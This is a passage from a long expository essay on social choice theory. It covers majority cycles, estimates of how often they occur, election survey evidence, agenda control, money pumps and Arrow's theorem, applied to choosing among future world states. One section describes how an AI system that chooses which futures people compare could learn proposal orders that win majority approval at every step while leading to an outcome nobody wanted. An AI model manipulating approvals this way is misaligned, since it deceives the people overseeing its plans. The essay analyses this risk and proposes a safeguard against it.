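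A majority can defeat any division, because two people can always take everything from a third who has something and split it between themselves. Even an equal division loses to (50, 50, 0). No division is unanimously worse than another, since a larger share for one person always means a smaller share for someone else.

The uncovered set doesn't help much either. For example, (60, 0, 40) beats (50, 50, 0) but doesn't cover it, because (50, 50, 0) beats (49, 1, 50), which beats (60, 0, 40). A similar third division exists whenever the losing division gives something to at least two people. The uncovered set therefore excludes only divisions that give one person all 100 units, so (98, 2, 0) is as acceptable by this standard as an equal split.

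In larger groups, the majorities in a cycle can be close to unanimous. Suppose n people hold shares of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 units. At each step, everyone gains one unit except the person with the most, who drops to zero. All but one person prefer each new division to the previous one, yet after n steps everyone has their original share again. With 100 people, every vote passes with 99% support, which is the highest level that all the votes in a cycle of 100 options can reach.

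Two world states can differ only in how land, wealth and power are divided. If people rank such states only by their own share, cycles are unavoidable. Cycles can be avoided if enough people care about fairness. For example, if more than half of the population ranks the equal division first, that division is a Condorcet winner. So whether majorities are cyclic depends partly on whether people's rankings are allowed to reflect their own gain.

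### Building a world state issue by issue

People can avoid comparing whole world states by settling each issue separately and combining the results. On the map of growth and wild land, they could vote on growth alone and then on wild land alone. Each vote is along a single line, so each has a median winner. No proposal that changes only one of the two can beat the combined result, but unless Plott's symmetry holds, some proposal that changes both will. The combined result also depends on how the issues are divided. Miller notes that rotating the axes of the map changes the winning point, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

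With yes-or-no issues, the combined result can be one that nobody voted for. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed how this happens. Endriss (2011), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, gives their example as follows, with 13 voters and three propositions:

| Votes on the three propositions | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| yes, no, no | 3 |
| no, yes, no | 3 |
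| no, no, yes | 3 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes | 1 |
| no, no, no | 0 |

Six people vote for each proposition and seven vote against it, so all three fail. The outcome (no, no, no) is the only one of the eight combinations that nobody supports.

This isn't necessarily a bad outcome. Brams and colleagues stress that it is nobody's first choice, but that doesn't mean most voters would prefer something else. Suppose the propositions are unrelated and each voter likes a combination better the more of their own three votes it matches. Then no, no, no beats every other combination head to head. But suppose the propositions are three ways to supply a civilisation with energy, and everyone would consider it a disaster to have none of them. Every voter said yes to at least one, so all 13 may rank the winning combination last. The ballots are the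 same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the winning combination is a Condorcet winner or everyone's last choice.

Brams and colleagues found a large real example in the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters, who voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. No one voted for the winning combination. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since 28 yes-or-no votes can be combined in about 268 million ways. Their result for three related environmental bond issues is more telling. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three.

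Brams and colleagues also show that every majority cycle is a case of this paradox, because no consistent person shares all the majority preferences in it.

Issue-by-issue voting works best when preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. Miller shows that the combination of majority winners is then the only possible Condorcet winner, but it can still lose to another combination. Suppose three voters consider two proposals, to settle space and to restore wilderness. The first voter wants both. The second wants only settlement, and cares more about stopping restoration than about getting settlement. The third wants only restoration, and cares more about stopping settlement than about getting restoration. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but the second and third voters would rather have neither than both, so passing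 both loses to passing neither.

Miller supplies rankings of the remaining combinations that make all four form a cycle: passing both proposals beats passing settlement alone, settlement alone beats restoration alone, restoration alone beats passing neither, and passing neither beats passing both. The separate votes don't reveal the cycle because nobody has to choose between passing both proposals and passing neither.

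## How often majority cycles occur

The probability of a majority cycle depends on how voters' rankings are distributed. Theorists have calculated it under several assumptions. The most common is impartial culture, under which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely.

### Models with three options

With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles, all equally likely under impartial culture. Majorities are cyclic only if the voters hold A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one each, or the other three rankings, one each. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, have a cycle.

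As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 8.77%, a limit that the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud worked out in 1952. In a very large population, each of the three votes (A against B, B against C, C against A) is equally likely to go either way. If the votes were independent, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time. But each voter ranks the options consistently, and of the three rankings that put A above B, only A-B-C also puts B above C. Any two of the margins therefore have a correlation of −1/3, which lowers the chance of a cycle from 1/4 to 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 8.77%. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (Kim and Shin, 2026) proves that, with three or more options and an odd number of voters, the chance of having no Condorcet winner always rises when two voters are added.

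Impartial culture is an unrealistic model of a large population. With eight billion voters, it implies that almost every head-to-head vote would end within 0.002 percentage points of 50%, so the 8.77% is the probability of a cycle of near-ties.

Another model, impartial anonymous culture, treats every way of dividing the population among the six rankings as equally likely, which allows for wider majorities. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) gives the probability of a cycle under this model as 6.25% in the limit of large populations. Liu and colleagues drew the six shares at random and found that about 6% of the draws met the condition for a cycle.

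In the normal spatial model, options are points on a map and people's ideal points form a bell-shaped cloud. The chance of a cycle then approaches zero as the population grows. Any line that misses the cloud's centre has more than half of the voters on the centre's side, so the option nearer the centre wins each pairwise vote. The majority votes therefore rank the options by distance from the centre. Song reports that Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found that this kind of model fits real rankings better than the two impartial models, and that with 1,000 simulated voters it produced cycles 0.53% of the time. But the result relies on the cloud being symmetric, which is another form of Plott's condition, and it fails if people form three separate clusters.

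Cycles are most likely when a population draws only from the rotations of one ranking, with equal probability, such as the A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B of the three groups in the opening example. The voting theorist William Gehrlein had argued that impartial culture, which has no agreement in it, was the worst case, but Sauermann (2022) disproved this in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*. With these rotations, B ranks above A only for people who put B first, and the same holds for C against B and A against C. A Condorcet winner therefore exists only if more than half of the voters draw the same ranking. With three voters, the chance of a cycle is 22%, four times the figure for impartial culture, where purely random rankings produce this pattern of disagreement less often. As the population grows, the chance of a cycle with these rotations approaches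 100%.

### More options

Under impartial culture, Condorcet winners quickly become rarer as the number of options grows. Simulations with 25 voters gave these results:

| Number of options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

Kim and Shin proved that every added option lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd and at least three. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari had already shown in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (2005) that, in the limit of infinitely many voters, the chance falls steadily to zero as options are added.

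In 1971, Robert May found how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner falls for three voters as the number of options grows. With n options, the chance is about 2.78/√n, which is roughly 28% for a hundred options and 2.8% for ten thousand. Sauermann found the rate for every odd number of voters, which had been an open question for about fifty years. With 2k − 1 voters, where k make a majority, the chance shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k), which is n^(−1/2) for three voters, n^(−2/3) for five and close to 1/n for a large committee.

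The exponent reflects how high a winner has to rank with the voters. Suppose each of three voters gives every option a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the lowest number first. If an option has the small numbers x, y and z, a rival beats it when at least two voters give the rival a lower number, which happens with probability of about xy + yz + xz. With n rivals, the option is likely to go unbeaten only if this sum is no more than about 1/n, so x, y and z typically have to be around 1/√n each. The chance of drawing three numbers that small is about 1/n^(3/2). Any of the n options could win, so the chance that one of them does is about n times this, or 1/√n. With ten thousand options, a winner would typically have to be in roughly the top hundred on all three lists.

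Cycles among some of the options are much more common than the lack of a Condorcet winner. Ten options contain 120 sets of three. If each set has an 8.77% chance of being cyclic, about ten will be cyclic on average. A hundred options contain 161,700 sets of three, of which about 14,000 would be cyclic.

### Many options or many people?

Liu and colleagues proved that, under impartial culture, cycles become almost certain as the number of options grows. The chance of at least one cycle among n options is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The same constants work for any number of voters from three upwards.

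The chance of avoiding cycles falls quickly as options are added because there are more separate sets of three that could be cyclic. For example, 300 options can be divided into 100 such sets. Under impartial culture, voters' rankings within one set are independent of their rankings within the others. With an odd number of voters, three or more, each set has at least a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, so the chance that none of the 100 is cyclic is at most about 0.3%.

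Liu and colleagues also proved a version for the Luce model, in which some options are more popular than others. Each option has a positive weight. A person picks their first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice in the same way from the options that remain. The bound has the same form, but the constants now depend on the number of voters and on the smallest and largest weights allowed, so it describes a fixed group of people as the number of options grows.

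If the options stay fixed and the population grows instead, cycles become unlikely under the Luce model. A person ranks option i above option j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the options' weights. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 6, 5 and 4. Then A beats B with an expected 54.5% of the vote, B beats C with 55.6% and A beats C with 60%. Three voters could still produce a cycle by chance. With 10,000 voters, each vote share has a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, so the majority ranking will almost certainly be A, B, C. In general, when the weights are all different, a large enough population will almost certainly rank the options by weight, without a cycle.

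Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the probability of a cycle converges to one exponentially fast under the Luce model, but they don't say that this happens as the number of options grows. A reader could easily assume that the population is growing instead, in which case the claim would be false.

Which effect is stronger for humanity depends on how many options there are and how close together their weights are. Suppose eight billion people follow a Luce model and the weights are evenly spaced between 1 and 2. With 3,000 options, even neighbouring weights are far enough apart that the majority ranking is almost certainly transitive. With 30,000, the expected lead of one option over its neighbour is about as large as the random variation in the vote, so some cycles are practically unavoidable. But the options in these cycles are nearly tied with each other, so picking any one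 of them would go against only a very narrow majority.

Liu and colleagues extended Sauermann's rate of decline in the chance of a Condorcet winner to Luce models with bounded weights, up to logarithmic factors. Their result also assumes a fixed number of voters, and it is informative only when there are extremely many options. With 101 voters and equal weights, its explicit upper bound on that chance drops below 100% only when the number of options has about 400 quadrillion digits. The true chance may fall much sooner, but this bound doesn't establish that.

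In the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more swaps separate it from one reference ranking. The model behaves like the Luce model in large populations. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit as trivial, because the probability that the reference ranking's top option is the Condorcet winner approaches one.

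Both models assume that everyone's ranking is a noisy version of the same order. That may be reasonable when voters are judging which of several answers is correct, but it rules out the kind of disagreement that produces the cycle of A, B and C. In a large population of independent voters, the majority relation reproduces the pattern in the underlying distribution, so if that pattern is cyclic, a larger population makes the cycle more certain.

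### Elections and surveys

The models can't show which kind of distribution real people have. Ordinary ballots record only a first choice, so researchers rely on surveys and the few elections in which people rank the candidates.

Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 elections held between 1996 and 2021, 212 of them parliamentary. In surveys after each election, people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings of 424,413 respondents into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated options last. To allow for sampling error, they redrew each survey's respondents at random 10,000 times and looked for cycles in each new sample.

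Every parliamentary election had a Condorcet winner, and in 198 of them so did all 10,000 redrawn samples. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 appeared to lack one, and 73.9% of its redrawn samples still gave a transitive order. For some of the elections, the surveys include weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. When Barbaro and Kurella applied the weights for Peru, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 samples, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. The original cycle was therefore probably due to who had answered the survey. For Croatia in 2007, however, weighting produced cycles in 11.4% of the samples.

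Close results alone are not enough for a cycle, as the Dutch election of 2017 shows. In a sample of 938 people, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only about 5% of the sample had the ranking that helps reverse both at once, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Adding people with other rankings would mostly reverse one result and strengthen the other, or change neither.

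Barbaro and Kurella also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including sets whose members all lose to a Condorcet winner. Only 5 of the 8,099 sets (0.06%) were cyclic.

Song found a similar rate in the monthly Politbarometer surveys of German voters. Between 1977 and 2019, respondents scored politicians from −5 to 5, with about eleven politicians and 930 respondents in a typical survey. Of the 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 (0.11%) were cyclic, including some with ties. The true rate may be lower, because Song compared each pair of politicians using only the people who had scored both. The three comparisons in a set could therefore involve somewhat different groups of people, which can produce a cycle even if no single group would.

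These rates apply to single sets of three politicians, but a survey with eleven politicians contains 165 such sets. The 206 cycles came from 1,022 surveys, so up to about a fifth of the surveys may have had at least one cycle.

Song's data also suggest that cycles are rare because majorities mostly follow a single order of general popularity, much as they do in a Luce model with unequal weights. In the 41,512 pairs of politicians whose median scores differed, the politician with the lower median won the head-to-head vote only 213 times.

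Elections with ranked ballots record voters' rankings directly, so researchers don't have to derive them from ratings. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) collected nearly 2,000 such elections, along with polls that people had set up on a free internet voting service.

| Source | Elections or polls | Average number of options | Average number of voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
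| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |

(The averages for the internet polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

The two American exceptions were a school board election in Oakland in 2022 and a city council election in Minneapolis in 2021. In the Minneapolis election, where about 10,000 people voted, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In both elections, the smallest of the three head-to-head margins was under 50 votes.

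The internet polls look very different, but a poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie rather than a cycle, and exact ties are common with a few dozen voters or fewer. In an earlier set of polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Polls with many voters may differ from small ones in other ways, but this decline would be expected if most of the cycles arose by chance because few people voted.

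A 2014 review by the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen found a much higher rate, with 25 cases of the paradox in 265 elections, or 9.4%. Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical relevance was still unsettled. (Song puts the number of studies behind this count at 47, while another summary gives 37.) The 9.4% probably overstates how often cycles occur, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has one. The count also mixes large elections with votes in small bodies. For national elections, Barbaro and Kurella find only two probable cases in earlier work, Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

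### A conflicting result from the same surveys

Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, seem to contradict Barbaro and Kurella, although they used the same international survey programme. They tested whether each party in 196 surveys was a Condorcet winner, and in 113 of the surveys they rejected that hypothesis for every party.

Most of the conflict comes from how the two studies treat people who like two parties equally. Suppose 45% of respondents prefer party A to party B, 30% prefer B and 25% are indifferent. Barbaro and Kurella count A as the winner because more people prefer it. Desai and Kalandrakis require more than half of all respondents to strictly prefer the winner, so neither party wins. A survey can therefore lack a winner under their definition without having a cycle. Desai and Kalandrakis also tested the weaker claim that no majority strictly prefers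 another party to a given party. In every survey, there was at least one party for which they couldn't reject this claim.

Barbaro and Kurella's definition is better for estimating how often cycles occur. But the other result shows that a Condorcet winner may have the support of less than half of the population in some of its contests. The same will be true in a contest between two world states if many people are indifferent between them or can't say which they prefer.

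### Do these results apply to world states?

A common explanation for the lack of cycles is that voters see parties on a left-right line and have roughly single-peaked preferences. Barbaro and Kurella's data partly support this. Distance on that line accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings, and respondents rank centrist parties last less often than others. But in most of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe the ratings, and cycles were still almost absent.

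Film ratings show how often cycles occur when party ideology isn't involved. Song describes work by Nicholas Mattei, who used the star ratings of 480,189 Netflix customers to compare films three at a time, keeping only sets with more than 350 voters. In three random samples of 2,000 films, between 0.04% and 0.06% of the sets were cyclic. So cycles can be rare even when the options aren't sorted from left to right. They may be rare simply because some options are more popular than others with most kinds of people. This could be true of world states too. Most people would presumably prefer a peaceful and prosperous future to one with famine and war, whatever else they disagree about.

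The number of options is a bigger obstacle. A thousand world states contain about 166 million sets of three. If only 0.06% of these were cyclic, as in the elections Barbaro and Kurella studied, there would still be about 100,000 cycles. Many of them might involve near-ties or futures that nobody would choose, so a Condorcet winner could still exist. But a complete majority ranking of the thousand states would be impossible.

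Existing parties also occupy only a few of the positions that a party could take. Desai and Kalandrakis illustrate this with five voters and four parties on a two-dimensional map. Party A beats each of the other three but would lose to a fifth position that no party holds. Surveys can't reveal such a defeat because they cover only existing parties. A system that searches for the best future would also search the empty positions, and by Plott's theorem it would, for any given option, almost always find one that beats it.

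The election record is therefore most relevant to a choice among a few very different futures, some much more popular than others. Even then, it can't rule out a split like the one over A, B and C. It is much less relevant to a choice among the many variations that remain once the unpopular futures are gone, especially if these differ mainly in who gets more land or influence.

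## What happens when a system acts on a cyclic majority

When no vote is tied, a score that ranks the winner of every head-to-head vote above the loser exists if and only if the majority relation contains no cycle. Liu and colleagues prove this for a language model's responses, but the proof works for any finite list of options, including world states. The score only has to put each pair in the right order, and the gap between two scores needn't reflect the size of the majority. If there is a cycle, no scoring method can match every majority vote.

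### Proving the link between cycles and scores

One half of the proof extends the earlier argument about A, B and C to cycles of any length. A score that agreed with every majority would have to fall at each step around the cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

For the other half, suppose there is no cycle, and score each option by the number of options it beats. If X beats Y, then X also beats everything that Y beats. Otherwise some Z would lose to Y but beat X, and the three would form a cycle. So X has all of Y's wins plus its win over Y, which gives it the higher score. (Liu and colleagues prove this half differently, by arranging the options in a line so that each beats the next.)

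Counting wins can fail when there are ties. If X beats Y and ties with two other options, while Y beats both of those, Y has more wins than X despite losing to it. A suitable score still exists, such as one that puts X first and Y second.

Liu and colleagues also show which majorities a score can agree with when there is a cycle. If there are no ties, the options divide into tiers in exactly one way. Every option in a higher tier beats every option in a lower one, and each tier is either a single option or a set with one cycle running through all its members. The highest tier is the top cycle. A score can agree with every majority between tiers, so it has to go against a majority only inside a tier with several options. It might correctly place all the futures with famine and war at the bottom and still go against a majority among the futures at the top.

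### Three approved steps to a worse world

Instead of using a score, a system could move to any world state that a majority prefers to the current one. If it reaches a Condorcet winner, it stops. If there is none and the system keeps considering every option, it never settles, because every state loses to some other state.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that a stopping rule ends the process, but the result may be arbitrary. Suppose the system drops an option as soon as it loses a vote. If the first vote is between A and C, C wins and then loses to B, so B is the final winner. If the system starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A and B, the final winner is C.

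The result can also be worse than arbitrary. Suppose the world is now in state C, with a smaller population and large areas of wilderness. Let D stand for a damaged version of C, in which people have cleared the wilderness and let it grow back with fewer species. (This is not the compromise that had the same letter in the first section.) Everyone thinks D is worse than C, and the rankings are:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
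|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | D | A | B |

Groups 1 and 2 vote to move from C to B. Groups 1 and 3 then vote to move from B to A, and groups 2 and 3 vote to move from A to D. Two thirds of humanity approve each step, yet all three groups rank D below C, the state they started in. Restricting the system to the top cycle doesn't prevent this, because D beats A and so is also in the top cycle.

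A system that keeps acting on majority preferences will leave D, since B and C both beat it, but will later return to it. Suppose that at each step the system picks one of the other three states at random and moves there if a majority prefers it to the present state. In the long run, the system spends 40% of its time in B, 30% in C, 20% in A and 10% in D.

A system could first exclude every state that everyone considers worse than some other state, but a single person who prefers D to C is enough for D to pass this test, and among billions of people there will probably be a few. The uncovered set is a more robust filter because it depends only on majorities. It excludes D because C beats D and also beats A, the only state that D beats.

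### Whoever orders the votes can choose the winner

Someone who controls the order of the votes can make any option in the top cycle win, provided that people always vote for whichever of the two options they prefer. The method is to follow the cycle from the desired winner, listing the options so that each beats the next, and then hold the votes starting from the bottom of the list. With the four states, these orders work:

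| Desired result | Order in which the states enter | Winners of the three votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | D, C, B, A | C, B, A |
| B | A, D, C, B | D, C, B |
| C | B, A, D, C | A, D, C |
| D | C, B, A, D | B, A, D |

Each order includes all four states, and every vote is counted correctly. Options outside the top cycle don't limit the organiser, who can put them first so that they lose to the first option from inside it. When the options are points on a map, McKelvey's theorem shows that the top cycle can include virtually all of them, in which case the organiser can get almost any result.

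Voters who know the full order of votes can sometimes protect themselves. In the last row of the table, the final vote is against D, which would beat A but lose to B or C. A vote for A over B in the second round is therefore in effect a vote for D. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to D, so they vote for B, although A is group 1's favourite. B then beats D in the final vote.

Voters gain less from looking ahead when someone can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who has this power but cannot commit to future proposals. Even when voters have foresight, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy is in force at the start. The result requires preferences to meet a condition that holds in rich sets of options, including points on a map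 and divisions of a fixed amount.

Control over which options come to a vote can matter as much as control over their order. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y. The other 40% can propose a third option, Z, that splits the majority:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Y-Z-X | 40% |
| X-Y-Z | 35% |
| Z-X-Y | 25% |

Z now beats X with 65% of the vote, and Y beats Z with 75%. If the vote between X and Z comes first, the original minority gets Y.

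### The dispute over the Wilmot Proviso

The American political scientist William Riker argued that losing factions create cycles like this in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he read Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. One of his main historical examples was the Wilmot Proviso. In 1846, President Polk asked Congress for money that would in effect begin the acquisition of the northern half of Mexico, and northern Democrats in the House moved the proviso as an amendment to ban slavery in the new lands.

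This gave the House three options: the money alone, the money with the proviso, and neither. Riker claimed that members' preferences among them were cyclic and that the least wanted option, neither, prevailed at first.

In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie (2003) rejects both claims. He argues that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record and that there is no cycle once the vote is read correctly. He attributes the bill's initial failure to mischief and blunders. The chapter is from his book *Democracy Defended*, which also disputes other cycles that Riker claimed to find.

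The House votes of August 1846, as New World Encyclopedia's *Wilmot Proviso* reports them, support Mackie. The House added the proviso by 83 votes to 64, defeated an attempt to shelve the bill by 94 to 78, and passed the amended bill by 85 to 80. Taken at face value, these votes mean the amended bill beat both the original bill and no bill, which rules out a cycle among the three.

But members may not have voted for what they preferred. Someone who wanted no bill could have voted for the proviso hoping it would defeat the bill, and the totals can't rule this out. Even so, the totals are better evidence against a cycle than a misread vote is evidence for one.

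The original version, without the proviso, eventually won anyway. According to House Divided's *Wilmot Proviso (McPherson, 2001)*, the proviso never came to a vote in the Senate in 1846. The House passed it again in February 1847, but the Senate passed the spending bill without it. Under heavy pressure from the administration, 23 northern Democrats in the House then gave way. A second chamber and a president who could apply pressure were enough to defeat the House majority, whether or not the House's preferences were cyclic.

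### When an AI system chooses the comparisons

An AI system that asks people to compare futures can have the same power as an agenda setter. It may decide which pairs to ask about, in what order, and when to stop. It may also write the descriptions of the futures, and so decide what the options are.

The order in which a system proposes changes can affect the result even if the system has no aim of its own. Suppose it starts from the present state, proposes one change at a time and stops after a fixed number of questions. If majorities are cyclic, allowing a few more questions could lead to a different future. A system that has an aim, or that developers reward for getting plans approved, could learn which orders of proposals succeed.

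In either case, anyone checking the votes afterwards would find a majority for every change. Approval of each step is therefore weak evidence that people approve of the overall change. A simple safeguard is to move to a proposed state only if a majority prefers it to every earlier state.

With the four states, a system that starts at C can move to B but no further, because A and D both lose to C. Such a system always stops, since it can never return to an earlier state. If it considers every option before stopping, it also can't stop at a state when everyone prefers another. If it stopped at X while everyone preferred Y, Y would beat X and every state that X beats, including all the earlier ones, so the system could still have moved to Y.

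This safeguard prevents the worst result but doesn't make the choice neutral, because the result depends on where the system starts. If it starts at C, it ends at B. From B it ends at A, and from A it ends at C.

The order stops mattering if people compare every pair before the system acts. Four states need only six comparisons, but a thousand need 499,500, so the system would have to predict most of the answers. Even with all the answers, it would still need a rule for choosing within the top cycle.

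### Money pumps

The path from C to D is a version of the money pump, a sequence of trades in which someone with cyclic preferences pays for what they could have kept for free. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

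The head of department lets Mr. S. move from assistant to associate professor for a small payment, and from associate to full professor for another $25. The head then offers to make him an assistant professor again for a further payment. Philosophers use such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* sets out to answer the common reply that someone with cyclic preferences could see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump. Suppose someone shares the majority's preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) and starts with A. They are offered C for A, then B for C, and finally A− for B, where A− is A with a small added cost. They would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A−. Because they prefer C to A−, they refuse the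 second offer and keep C.

Other money pumps work even against people who look ahead. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that relies on a persistent exploiter. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids that pump's doubtful assumption that people would keep trusting their own rationality even after making an irrational choice.

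Gustafsson's version, the upfront money pump, asks for the payment first, and it works on the three groups too. They start with A and know in advance that they will vote on up to three offers, each of which ends the process if they accept it:

1. They can accept A−, which is slightly worse than A for everyone.
2. If they refuse, they can swap A for B.
3. If they refuse again, they can swap A for C or keep A.

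The outcome follows from working backward from the last vote. In that vote, groups 2 and 3 would choose C over A, so refusing the second offer leads to C. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C and would accept the second offer, so refusing the first leads to B. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A− to B if A− is only slightly worse than A, so they accept the first offer. All three groups end up with A−, though they would all rather have kept A.

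Every voter in this example has a consistent ranking, looks ahead and votes for the better of the two outcomes on offer. The argument that cyclic preferences are irrational needs more than this result, however. Its premises, in simplified form, don't all carry over to a group:

| Premise | Does it hold for a cyclic majority? |
|---|---|
| An agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X if it becomes slightly worse. | Yes, unless the majority is so narrow that a small cost reverses it. |
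| The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. | Only if voters can predict how other people will vote. If they can't, the standard pump may work. |
| Only the options still within reach matter to a choice. | Yes, unless a law or contract restricts later votes. |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. | This is doubtful, because no single group could have kept A by its own votes. |
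| The sequence of offers is possible. | Only if people can really move between the states. |
| Preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are always irrational. | Only if the standards for a person also apply to a group. |

Davidson and colleagues allow firms, families and countries to have preferences, as well as individuals, which suggests that they would apply the argument to groups. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people don't usually call majority rule irrational for producing cycles. Whether a group ranking has to be transitive is a separate dispute. Either way, a designer still has a practical problem, because everyone has lost something and gained nothing in return.

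The likelihood of exploitation also matters more to a designer than to Gustafsson. He argues that a possible case is enough to prove cyclic preferences irrational, and doesn't claim that they are likely to have bad effects. A designer has to ask who could make the offers, and whether the system's own search for approved changes could produce the same sequence by accident.

### Can a group refuse to trade?

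Groups 1 and 3 could avoid the upfront pump by agreeing to refuse all three offers, since both prefer A to A−. But group 3 would want to break the agreement at the last vote, where it prefers C. Gustafsson thinks an individual in this position can't rationally stick to the plan, because they would have to choose against their preference. He treats the ability to bind oneself as an additional option, which might have drawbacks.

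Groups can often make binding agreements through contracts and constitutions, but these agreements bring the cycle back in another form. Group 2 can offer group 3 a better deal, in which they both vote for C. Group 1 can then offer group 2 a deal to vote for B, and group 3 can offer group 1 the deal for A again. The outcome depends on which agreement becomes binding first.

The group could instead require unanimous consent for every change. That would stop both the upfront pump and the path from C to D, since some members oppose the first step of each. But unless everyone agreed on an alternative, the world would then stay in its starting state even if two thirds of humanity wanted to leave it.

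### Reversible and irreversible choices

If people can undo every change without loss, cycling does little harm, and each group may even get its favourite future for a while. But real changes usually involve some loss. Once people have left C and cleared the wilderness, they can only return to D, where the wilderness has fewer species. The lost species take the place of the payments an exploiter would collect, so the group can end up worse off without anyone making exploitative offers. Each further trip around the cycle could leave fewer species, until the losses are large enough to change how people vote.

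Making a choice irreversible doesn't prevent a pump. In the upfront version, accepting A− ends the process, and the last step of the path from C to D could be permanent too. Agenda control also matters more when a choice is irreversible, because the people who lose the last vote can't reverse it later. But before making an irreversible choice, people can compare all the states on paper. They would discover that everyone prefers C to D, and they could rule out D without taking any of the steps that lead to it. They would also discover that A, B and C form a cycle, and further head-to-head votes among those three would not settle which one to make permanent.

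## Arrow's theorem and the case for giving up a transitive group ranking

A designer could try to escape the cycle of A, B and C by replacing majority voting with another way of combining rankings. Arrow's theorem limits what any such rule can do. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for all rankings R₁, …, Rₙ |
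| Ordering | The group's ranking is always complete and transitive. | xRy or yRx; if xRy and yRz, then xRz |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group. | if xPᵢy for every i, then xPy |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. | if each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, so does f |
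| Non-dictatorship | No one's preferences always prevail. | there is no person d such that xP_d y always implies xPy |

Here Rᵢ is person i's ranking, and f is the rule that produces the group ranking R. xRy means x ranks at least as high as y, and xPy means x ranks strictly higher. Majority voting meets every condition except ordering.

### Why equal treatment leads to a cycle

A simpler argument, which assumes more than Arrow did, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a rule decides each pair of options separately, counts everyone equally and favours no option in advance. Two of three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. These contests differ only in the names of the groups and options, so the rule must decide all three in the same way. Either the larger side wins every contest, which produces the familiar cycle, or the smaller side wins every contest,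 which reverses the cycle, or all three contests are ties.

A three-way tie is at least a consistent ranking. But Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that a rule with such ties becomes inconsistent elsewhere. Suppose A and B tie whenever groups 1 and 3 prefer A and group 2 prefers B. Now consider two other profiles:

| | Groups 1 and 3 | Group 2 |
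|---|---|---|
| First profile | A-B-C | B-C-A |
| Second profile | A-C-B | C-B-A |

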